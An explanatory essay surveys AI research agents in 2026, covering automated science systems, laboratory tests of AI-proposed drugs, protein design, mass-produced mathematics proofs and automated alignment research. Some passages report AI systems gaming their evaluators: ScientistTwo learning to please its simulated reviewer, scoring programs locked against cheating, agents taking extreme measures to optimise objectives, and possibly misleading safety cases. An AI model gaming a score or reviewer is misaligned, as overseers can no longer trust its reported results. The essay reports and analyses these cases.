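Scientists had to do a lot of work before and after each Kosmos run. For three of the discoveries, preliminary runs had gone in other directions when the team prepared the data differently. Separate runs on the same data may reach different findings, and nobody can steer a run once it has begun. In one case the team preferred the findings from cycle 8 to those from cycle 35, wrote new titles and summaries for them by hand, and had Kosmos produce the final report from these. Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims. At the measured accuracy, about five of those would be wrong, and an expert has to find them.

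### What the systems of 2026 added

The AI Scientist and Kosmos both start every project without experience from earlier ones. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that carries lessons from one project to the next. After each project, one agent records which research directions worked or failed and which programming techniques were reliable, and the other agents look these up during the next project. With this memory, the share of programs that ran successfully rose from 34% to 45%. In the stage where the system tries out its new method, however, the share barely moved, from 20.3% to 21.6%. The lessons helped with routine work, but past projects offer the least guidance for the new part of a study. A conference track for AI scientists accepted all six of the system's papers, and 26 of 82 submissions overall.

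ScientistTwo, a system from Google published in September 2026, adds much more testing. It starts from a published machine-learning paper with its code and benchmarks, lists the weaknesses of the paper's method and looks for a better one. It tries each idea on a small part of the data first and runs the full experiments only if the idea does well there. When a simulated reviewer criticises the draft, another agent runs new experiments in response. Pfister and his colleagues report that the system improved on 86 of 107 published methods. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average.

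An AI reviewer not used in developing ScientistTwo would accept 72% of the system's papers, but none of the three it judged from The AI Scientist's second version. ScientistTwo also seems to learn to please its simulated reviewer. On a subset of 49 problems, a second round of simulated review raised the acceptance rate with that reviewer from 80% to 94%, while the rate with the outside reviewer fell from 73% to 69%. The outside reviewer would also accept 97% of the human papers that those problems came from, all of which the conference had selected for distinction. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, add that nine human reviewers scored 33 of ScientistTwo's papers about as highly as accepted human papers, and that the average cost was about $3,800 per problem. They also note that nearly all the evidence comes from the system's builders.

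An audit of ScientistTwo's papers checked for faults that reviewers rarely look for. Without special precautions, the method described in the text did not match the code in 11 of 50 papers, and about 1% of the references failed verification. After the developers added agents to repair these faults, the audit found none in 49 papers.

Other developers have removed most of the pipeline. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) argue in *EurekAgent* that general coding agents are now good enough to plan their own research. They cite a benchmark of 40 research tasks on which two such agents, Claude Code and Codex, beat every specialised research system tested. EurekAgent therefore leaves the planning to the agents and controls their environment. A person supplies a problem and a scoring program. The agents can submit solutions and receive scores, but to prevent cheating they cannot open or alter the scoring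 program. For under $11, EurekAgent found a new best arrangement of 26 circles in a square, though the improvement, from a score of 2.635986 to 2.635999, hardly amounts to a new idea.

Gusev and Bernal Neira did not even give their agents a score. They had spent much of 2026 building tools to supervise agents closely, and came to think that the tools mostly got in the way. They then gave groups of standard coding agents a scope, a folder of papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making correct and useful progress. A fresh agent reviewed every result. Within weeks the agents, most of them running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked part of this work and found no major scientific error in that part.

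These results conflict less than they seem. ScientistTwo's extra structure mostly checks the work, while the structure that Gusev and Bernal Neira abandoned directed it. EurekAgent protects the scoring program, and the swarms kept their fresh reviewers. As models improve, they seem to need fewer instructions on how to do research, but developers still need ways to catch mistakes.

### Who made the decisions

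| System | Who chose the question | Where the data came from | Who picked the results | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (workshop test) | People set the theme and picked among the system's ideas | Public data or the system's own code; people chose one dataset | People, 3 of 37 write-ups | 3 |
| Kosmos | Scientists | Scientists | Kosmos wrote reports; scientists chose what to present | 3 |
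| EvoScientist | Researchers posed the queries; the team selected six ideas | Chosen during each project | The team submitted all six papers | 3 |
| ScientistTwo | People, by choosing published papers | The benchmarks of those papers | The system, by whether it beat the published method | 3 |
| EurekAgent | People | People, with a scoring program | The scoring program | 3 |
| Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents | Agents, within a scope that people set | Literature, computation and proofs | Nobody; the authors released everything | 4 |

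Kosmos belongs on step three, though it is often proposed for the top step. Scientists set its objective, and the wording of that objective affects what it investigates. The AI Scientist comes closer to step four because it came up with its own hypotheses, but people chose which ones to pursue in the workshop test.

Most of these systems also don't run a research programme, because they stop when a paper is done. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune describes a future goal of communities of AI agents that build on their own discoveries. EvoScientist's memory is a small step towards this, though people still pose each new query. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents moved from one result to the next for weeks.

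Some researchers use the same kind of system but make the decisions themselves. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports a paper that people verified and edited before an artificial-life conference accepted it as a main talk. Its authors describe the system as their tool and take responsibility for the claims. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) argues that researchers should aim to keep this control, partly because the ideas agents choose for themselves rarely show good scientific taste. The complaint fits Kosmos, whose developers admit they did not measure whether it chose the most interesting analyses. Gusev and Bernal Neira cannot yet say whether it fits their agents, because they expect a full review of the output to take months.

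## What happens when AI agents' ideas are tested in a laboratory?

A study done entirely on a computer can go from idea to result within hours, but biology and chemistry mostly need physical samples. There are two ways to test an AI agent's ideas on them. In the first, the agent proposes experiments, and people choose among them, carry them out and sometimes give the agent the results. In the second, called a closed loop, software turns the agent's plans into instructions for robots that handle the samples.

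In the first arrangement, people not only do the manual work but also drop weak ideas, turn an outline into a working protocol and replace materials they can't get. In a closed loop, engineers have to build these abilities into the system beforehand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, stresses that such a loop depends on far more than a language model, and that even a highly integrated laboratory may be limited to a narrow range of physical tasks. It also cites a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

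### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

Google's Co-Scientist works in the first way. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes three laboratory tests of its ideas. In all three, expert scientists guided the system and decided which experiments to run first.

The first test looked for existing drugs that could be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists picked five drugs from its 30 top-ranked ideas. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. That success rate is hard to interpret because the oncologists had already filtered the ideas by what they knew about the disease.

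Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was the strongest of the three. Its IC50, the concentration at which a drug has half of its maximum inhibiting effect, was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines and much higher in non-leukaemic cells. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug. An earlier trial had found that binimetinib on its own did little for heavily pretreated patients whose cancers had certain mutations. Co-Scientist proposed giving it at the start of treatment instead. But when the team later asked for a clinical analysis, Co-Scientist recommended the drug for frail, heavily pretreated patients, a group much like the one in the earlier trial.

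For a harder test, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback. Experts picked three of its candidates for testing. Two had limited effects, while the third, KIRA6, gave these results:

| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemic control) | 180 |
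| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells, which suggests that some dose could kill the cancer and spare healthy cells. But two of the other leukaemia lines needed five to ten times as much KIRA6 as the control cells. The drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, as the team proposes, but that explanation came after the results and needs a separate test.

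Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations, where a good ranking could save much more work. A list of 2,300 drugs contains about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion triples, far too many to screen. The team tested seven combinations in two cell lines. In one line, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, while in the other, some combinations strengthened the effects and others weakened them.

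The second area was liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts chose three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypotheses about proteins that control which genes are active. Drugs targeting the proteins in two of these hypotheses reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue, called organoids, without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the US as a cancer treatment.

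### The test against an unpublished result

It can take decades to find out whether a new hypothesis is right. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) avoided this wait by asking Co-Scientist a question whose answer a laboratory had already found but not yet published.

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached so many species of bacteria. cf-PICIs are stretches of DNA that move between bacteria inside virus-like particles and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. The team's experiments showed that these particles can use tails from various phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's tail attaches to particular bacteria and delivers DNA into them, so using different tails lets the particles enter bacteria they could not otherwise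 infect. Google's Co-Scientist took two days to produce hypotheses about the question, and it ranked the same explanation first. According to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, Penadés asked Google whether it had had access to his unpublished work, and the company said no.

Co-Scientist did have a large hint, since its input included the team's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs take phage tails. At that time the researchers believed the particles could use tails only from phages in the same cell. Penadés has said everything needed for the answer was already in print, in separate pieces. Co-Scientist may have done well because it was not limited by the assumption that had held the specialists back, which would be useful in a colleague.

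Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the laboratory's ten years is misleading, because the laboratory spent those years finding evidence as well as an idea, and Co-Scientist produced only the idea. The scientists also chose the question. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that they picked a topic they had thought about for more than ten years. They knew it was important and, by then, that it had an answer.

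### Robin and a drug for the eye

Robin, from FutureHouse, the organisation that later helped develop Kosmos, also leaves the experiments to people, but it gets the results back. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The work then went as follows:

1. From the name of the disease, Robin read 151 papers, proposed ten possible mechanisms and ranked a laboratory test for each. It settled on the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that clears away debris from the eye's light-sensing cells, and proposed looking for drugs that make these cells clear more.
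2. It read about 400 more papers, proposed 30 drug candidates and ranked them. People tested the top five.
3. Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, found that one of them, Y-27632, increased the uptake of debris. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug affects, and this experiment pointed to a gene that helps cells export fats.
4. Robin proposed more drugs, and people tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma and which acts on the same enzyme as Y-27632.

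*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". That is mostly fair, since Robin chose the mechanism and the candidates. But people chose the disease, turned Robin's outlines into working protocols, told Finch what kind of analysis to do and decided when to stop. Robin also proposed feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead because they already had them. The results therefore show that ripasudil makes cells in a dish take up more beads, but not that it protects sight.

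The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold in Finch's analysis but only 1.75-fold in a human analysis. Both analyses showed that the drug works in this test, but a 75% increase is a much weaker reason to start a drug programme than a 650% increase. The instrument measures light from thousands of individual cells, and the analyst has to decide which signals come from single, living cells and discard the rest. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that scientists make these choices differently and that Finch's results vary between runs. Robin can therefore run ten analyses and combine them, which evens out random differences but cannot remove an error that all ten share.

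Robin's idea was close to existing research. Its search had found a single paper reporting that Y-27632 helps such cells clear debris, and other researchers had already suggested this class of drug for the wet form of the disease. A commentary by Elemento, summarised in Clinical Laboratory International, similarly argues that the successful hypotheses of Robin and Co-Scientist largely recombine facts from the literature. Robin's makers agreed, in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that ripasudil was not a "move 37", a reference to the move with which a program surprised professional Go players in 2016. This limits the claim to originality more than the value of the work, since many useful drugs began as obvious ideas that nobody had tried.

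The version of the study published in *Nature* in May 2026 includes a less obvious candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily clock. Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to treat the disease this way. The study also includes tests in cells taken from human retinas. Both drugs would still need animal studies and clinical trials.

### A-Lab and the reading of measurements

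Finch's disagreement with the human analysts had a precedent in A-Lab, a closed-loop materials laboratory. A-Lab took ideas for recipes from the scientific literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Software then identified each product from its X-ray pattern and picked another recipe when one failed. *Google's latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers* (Griffin, 2025) recounts that the developers reported dozens of new compounds in 2023, but critics including Robert Palgrave of University College London found that none of them were new.

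The robots worked, but the interpretation of their results was the weak point. In a computer-predicted crystal, each kind of atom has its own fixed positions, whereas in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random. The ordered version may be a new compound and the disordered version a known one, yet their X-ray patterns can be almost identical. Software that looks for the predicted compound can therefore report success when the furnace contains the known one. An experienced crystallographer would be suspicious and look for the faint extra signals that distinguish the two.

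*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* draws the general lesson that checking whether the instruments worked requires a different evaluator from checking whether the scientific conclusion is valid. This matters most in a closed loop, because a misread result also determines the next experiment. For example, if the software wrongly records that a compound was made, it stops trying to make it.

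### The yeast laboratory at Chalmers

The closed loop at Chalmers involves more careful interpretation. Wik reports that King's group built it by adding language models and automated reasoning to Eve, an earlier robot scientist designed for drug discovery. Chalmers announced the results in September 2026, and *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

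Most of the hypotheses came from a logic program and a statistical model, not a language model. The logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about brewer's yeast for patterns, and the statistical model connected these patterns to the amounts of amino acids in the cells. One pattern was that cells with low resistance to lithium tend to contain little arginine, an amino acid. This led to the prediction that adding arginine would protect yeast from lithium. The system produced 1,933 hypotheses in this way. Language models then designed the experiments, and robots grew the yeast and prepared the samples for chemical analysis. Each experiment also included a different amino acid as a control, to show whether the effect was specific.

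Arginine did not protect the yeast from lithium. In all, Brunnsåker and colleagues report nine hypotheses, one of which they checked against data they already had. Six of the nine combinations clearly changed how well the yeast grew under stress, and the system had correctly predicted the direction of three of those six changes. Random guessing would be expected to do as well, although nine hypotheses are too few to measure skill. However, all three correctly predicted effects were specific to the amino acid in question, compared with one of the three that went the wrong way.

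The best result was that arginine makes caffeine more toxic to yeast. It was the only case in which the amino acid also built up inside the cells as predicted, so only this result supports both the predicted effect and the proposed explanation for it.

The system also completed one full cycle from experiment to new hypothesis to test. After an experiment with formic acid, it analysed the chemical contents of the cells and proposed that a related compound, aminoadipate, would protect them. Robots tested this, and aminoadipate gave partial protection. In the same formic acid experiment, the control, alanine, had accidentally produced a more dramatic effect by almost cancelling out the acid's damage, and a biologist might well have followed that up first.

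People prepared chemical stocks, moved some sample plates and files between machines, and reviewed each experiment for safety. They did no intellectual work after defining the system's scope. But that scope was narrow. Nearly every question was whether adding a particular nutrient changes how yeast copes with a particular stress, so the system mostly chose which nutrient and stress to test.

### Designing proteins that bind

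Protein design offers much larger numbers. The task is to invent a small protein that sticks to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Specialist AI models already do each part of this work. One type generates a shape that could fit the target, another finds an amino-acid sequence that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts whether the two proteins will hold together. Experts usually spend days or weeks running these models and sorting the output.

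Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a campaign in which Claude took over the experts' role. Staff chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, on how to design proteins. They then approved access requests, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs, but gave no further scientific guidance. Claude decided where on each target the proteins should attach, which specialist models to use and which 30 designs per target to submit.

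Two outside companies made and tested the proteins that Claude models had designed. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8%) bound their targets, compared with 10 to 15% in a typical campaign. At least one design bound for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because its measurements were unclear. Adaptyv, which measured the binding, did not know which Claude model had made each design.

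Claude Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% when it worked on all targets at once for 48 hours, and 35.1% when separate sessions spent 24 hours on one target each. The separate sessions also had more than twice as much computing time per target and included two targets that the joint session did not, so the difference may not be due to focus alone, which is what Anthropic presents the comparison as testing. The weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 22.6% on the joint task. It also designed binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, where Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why. Neither model produced a confirmed binder for maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives binders little to attach to.

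Binders also differ in strength, which biochemists express as the dissociation constant *K*_D. If the binder is at concentration *c*, and there is much more of it than of the target, then:

share of target molecules occupied = *c* ÷ (*c* + *K*_D)

A lower *K*_D therefore means a stronger binder. The best design in Adaptyv's earlier public competition for a target called RBX1 had a *K*_D of 25.7 nanomolar, while Claude's best had a *K*_D of 3.9. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, the competition design would occupy 28% of the target and Claude's would occupy 72%. Claude's designs also beat the winners of four other competitions, but not the best binder for a Nipah virus protein.

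OpenAI tried to have the language model do more of the design itself. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing ordinary code. In one example, the model proposed how two proteins might interact, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would allow it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialist models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for each of five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a well-known specialist model, reported a success rate of 19%.

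A second experiment started from antibodies and similar proteins that already bound their targets. The models rewrote the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 resulting versions (70%) still bound. The higher rate is unsurprising because the overall shape was already known to work.

The two companies set different tasks, so OpenAI's lower rate in the first experiment does not mean that GPT-6 is the worse protein designer. Claude was free to use the best public tools for every step, which is the sensible approach for anyone who just wants a binder. It is also the clearest case so far of one system combining the instrument view and the autonomy view, because an AI agent did the expert's job of operating the specialist models. People still chose the targets, and nobody sent the measurements back to Claude for another round. Adaptyv therefore calls the campaign an "open-loop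 experiment", and wants future agents to learn from each batch before they design the next.

### From binding to biological function

A binding test shows that a new protein exists in physical form, that it sticks to the target and how strongly. This is stronger evidence than a good score from another computer model because it is much harder to get by luck. But a protein can stick to a part of the target that has no role in the disease, or attach without changing what the target does. To block TNFα's signal, for example, a binder has to interfere with TNFα's contact with cells, which a test with purified proteins does not measure. A binder may also stick to other proteins in the body and cause harm.

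According to Adaptyv, the protein must next stay stable and be practical to manufacture, then have the intended effect in living cells, then in organoids or other realistic models, and finally in animals and patients. Each stage is harder than the one before. Ripasudil and KIRA6 had effects on living cells, so they are further along than any of the 354 binders, although the binders are more impressive as feats of design. Anthropic notes that small binders of this kind are not a standard form of medicine.

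## Why has autonomy gone furthest in mathematics and AI research?

More than a quarter of Claude's protein designs bound their targets, but two companies had to make and test 1,320 proteins to find out which. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model made progress on fewer than a tenth of the mathematics problems it tried, but still produced hundreds of new results. The low success rate did little harm because a wrong answer in mathematics takes little effort to detect.

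### The argument from verification

A verifier is anything that can tell whether a proposed answer is right, such as a proof checker, a test program or an experiment. Suppose an agent spends *c* on producing an answer, checking it costs *v*, and a share *p* of the answers are right. The agent then needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each right answer, so:

cost per right answer = (*c* + *v*) ÷ *p*

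Suppose an agent spends $1 on each attempt and is right once in 100 attempts. If a computer can check the answers almost for free, a right answer costs about $100. If each check is a laboratory test that costs $1,000 and takes a month, a right answer costs about $100,000, and a laboratory that runs one test at a time needs about eight years to find it. In practice, people choose the most promising candidates to test, as the oncologists did with Co-Scientist's drug ideas.

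Many laboratory tests are also only partly informative. If a share *s* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones pass the test, then:

share of passing answers that are right = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a test passes 80% of the same agent's right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, only 14% of the answers that pass will be right. In 10,000 attempts, 80 right answers and 495 wrong ones would pass. A proof checker almost never passes a wrong proof, so *f* is close to zero and nearly everything that passes is right, even if the agent rarely succeeds.

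Zitnik and colleagues note that AI methods have tightened known bounds on some decades-old problems in mathematics and program search by producing many possible answers and scoring each one. An agent in biomedicine would have to learn from feedback they call sparse, delayed and noisy, and keep reasoning over days or months while waiting for it.

Mathematics and AI research happen on computers, which surely helps, but that can't be the whole reason autonomy has gone furthest there. Kosmos also works entirely on a computer, yet many of its interpretations were wrong. No program can check whether an interpretation of a dataset is right, so Kosmos had no reliable way to discard the bad ones.

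### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. It had begun training the model only on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts covered 372 of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

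The model therefore succeeded on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3%, including partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those it tried.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. Each result took nearly 11 attempts, so if failures cost as much as successes, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

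So the model mostly made one long attempt at each of thousands of problems, rather than thousands of attempts at one, and OpenAI published what worked. OpenAI had to determine which attempts had worked, but the release supports the argument from verification less neatly than one might expect. The obvious verifier is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. By Leech and colleagues' count, only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof by 10 October. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, put the share of papers at about 45% in November.

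Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complains that outsiders can't tell whether the model used Lean while it searched or only afterwards. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for an earlier set of ten results, the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean proofs only after that. If the October results were produced the same way, Lean confirmed the answers but didn't help to find them.

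Easy verification may have mattered earlier, in training, where a model can practise on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. Marcus thinks OpenAI's system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI has not published enough to tell which.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Fourteen more proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this is a minimum because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts by then. Proof checkers reliably catch sign errors,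 which is a good reason to trust the results with Lean proofs more than the rest.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the system. Experts still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, because a flawless proof can prove the wrong theorem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed this for the October results.

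How hard it is to check a formal statement depends on the theorem. One of the October manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging it. A statement that needs hundreds of lines of new definitions would be much harder to check.

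People also supplied the problems, which mathematicians had spent decades finding and stating precisely enough for a yes or no answer. The choice of problems affects the success rate, so 9.3% is hard to compare with other success rates, including the rate of nearly half that OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement.

Humans also did most of the work of judging importance, and mathematicians had done much of it in advance by making certain conjectures famous. AI has begun to share this work. Leech and colleagues count 90 apparent proofs from a list of 500 leading open problems that AI systems had ranked. OpenAI sought advice on how to release the results from AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes the advisers as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion".

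People still had to understand the proofs. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found the manuscript closest to her own work impossible to read without AI help. It cited irrelevant papers and scattered its main claims throughout the text, so she had OpenAI's Astra model collect the claims. Explaining the proofs is therefore also partly automated, though a person had to notice what was missing and ask for it. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases and will pay for workshops on understanding the results.

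### The classification of finite simple groups and the Riemann hypothesis

The argument from verification applies best to formalisation, the translation of a known proof into a language like Lean. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Formalisation suits large teams of agents because the checker accepts or rejects each piece separately, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. However, people chose the theorem and the agents worked from a proof that earlier generations had found.

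The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed new ideas. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(1/2), whereas the October result gave a bound of roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶, these bounds are about a hundred million and about a hundred trillion, respectively.

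On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof, which he published as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof checkers. There is no version for human readers. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

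The evidence for how much Alpöge contributed is his own account, which MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises. He had been interested in the problem since his student days. He began with an easier version, then steered the search towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He gave much more direction than a single prompt would, so the most famous result of the autumn was less autonomous than most of OpenAI's 372, although no human could have written the proof out or checked it by hand.

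### AI research

Research on AI also has a verifier, though a weaker one. Someone with an idea for training a model can write the program, run it and score the result on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), often within hours or days. The score can be misleading, as it was in The AI Scientist's workshop paper, but getting one is still far quicker than running an experiment on cells.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model may overrate the work of a closely related model, so the 26% figure deserves little weight. The increase is more informative if any such bias was about the same in both months.

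An AI can also lead a piece of work under supervision without deciding that the work is worth doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. In one, AI development is largely automated but humans still set the research direction, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000. Even with that much automation, the AI would still fit the instrument view.

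The best-documented examples come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Results were scored from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 1, where it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Nine agents worked in parallel, repeatedly proposing ideas and running experiments. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that they reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

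In August 2026 a second project moved from one problem to ten. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose failures such as deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They chose them partly because public benchmarks already measured them. The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model less capable. The main measure was the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method closes:

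gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with the agents' methods and 68 with the humans'. The comparison is between methods the agents had refined through repeated testing and ideas that experienced researchers had proposed. It therefore shows what an agent gains from a verifier it can consult repeatedly, but not that the agents start with better ideas.

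An agent that optimises a score for long enough may find a way to raise it without fixing the problem. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had not seen, and in simulated conversations where another program tried to provoke bad behaviour. The best methods still worked in these tests, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These precautions are necessary. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on three such projects at Arcadia Impact, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have all recently reported agents taking extraordinary measures to optimise an objective.

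A harder problem is that much of alignment research has no benchmark. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer needs a safety case, a structured argument that the model won't cause serious harm. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if none is trying to sabotage the research. That fits the formula for partly informative tests, since a weak check lets through more wrong answers as the agents produce more. Models are also unreliable at judging which research proposals are worth pursuing, so a second model can't simply replace the missing benchmark.

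### Posed problems and research programmes

OpenAI's model received problems that mathematicians had already formulated, and Chen and colleagues' agents received ten failures with benchmarks attached. Someone who sees AI as an instrument can therefore accept every result so far and still say that the agents are answering other people's questions rather than running a research programme.

The best reply is that hard questions often can't be answered with existing tools, so whoever answers them has to invent some. One of the October manuscripts is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Researchers had tried to prove it using special codes that represent information so redundantly that a few spot checks reveal an inconsistency.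 Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the model's proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the long code and the short code that specialists knew. The model also proved the conjecture's main consequences without relying on the conjecture itself.

Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers is a similar case. It asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the version for whole-number solutions in 1970. The natural way to extend that result was to define the whole numbers within the fractions using a particular kind of formula, but nobody could find such a definition. The model's 62-page proof does not need one.

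Not all the October results are this inventive. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and one mathematician Leech and colleagues quote sees "nothing much" original in it. But the proof about Unique Games refutes the idea that these models only recombine known techniques. King's highest level of autonomy also includes creating new methods, though a system at that level would find its own problems too.

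Some of the results also seem to have led to others. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new results from the same release, and four of the October manuscripts cite the one on the zeta function. This looks a little like a research programme, but OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so for most of them outsiders can't tell whether the model or the staff decided to build on the earlier results.

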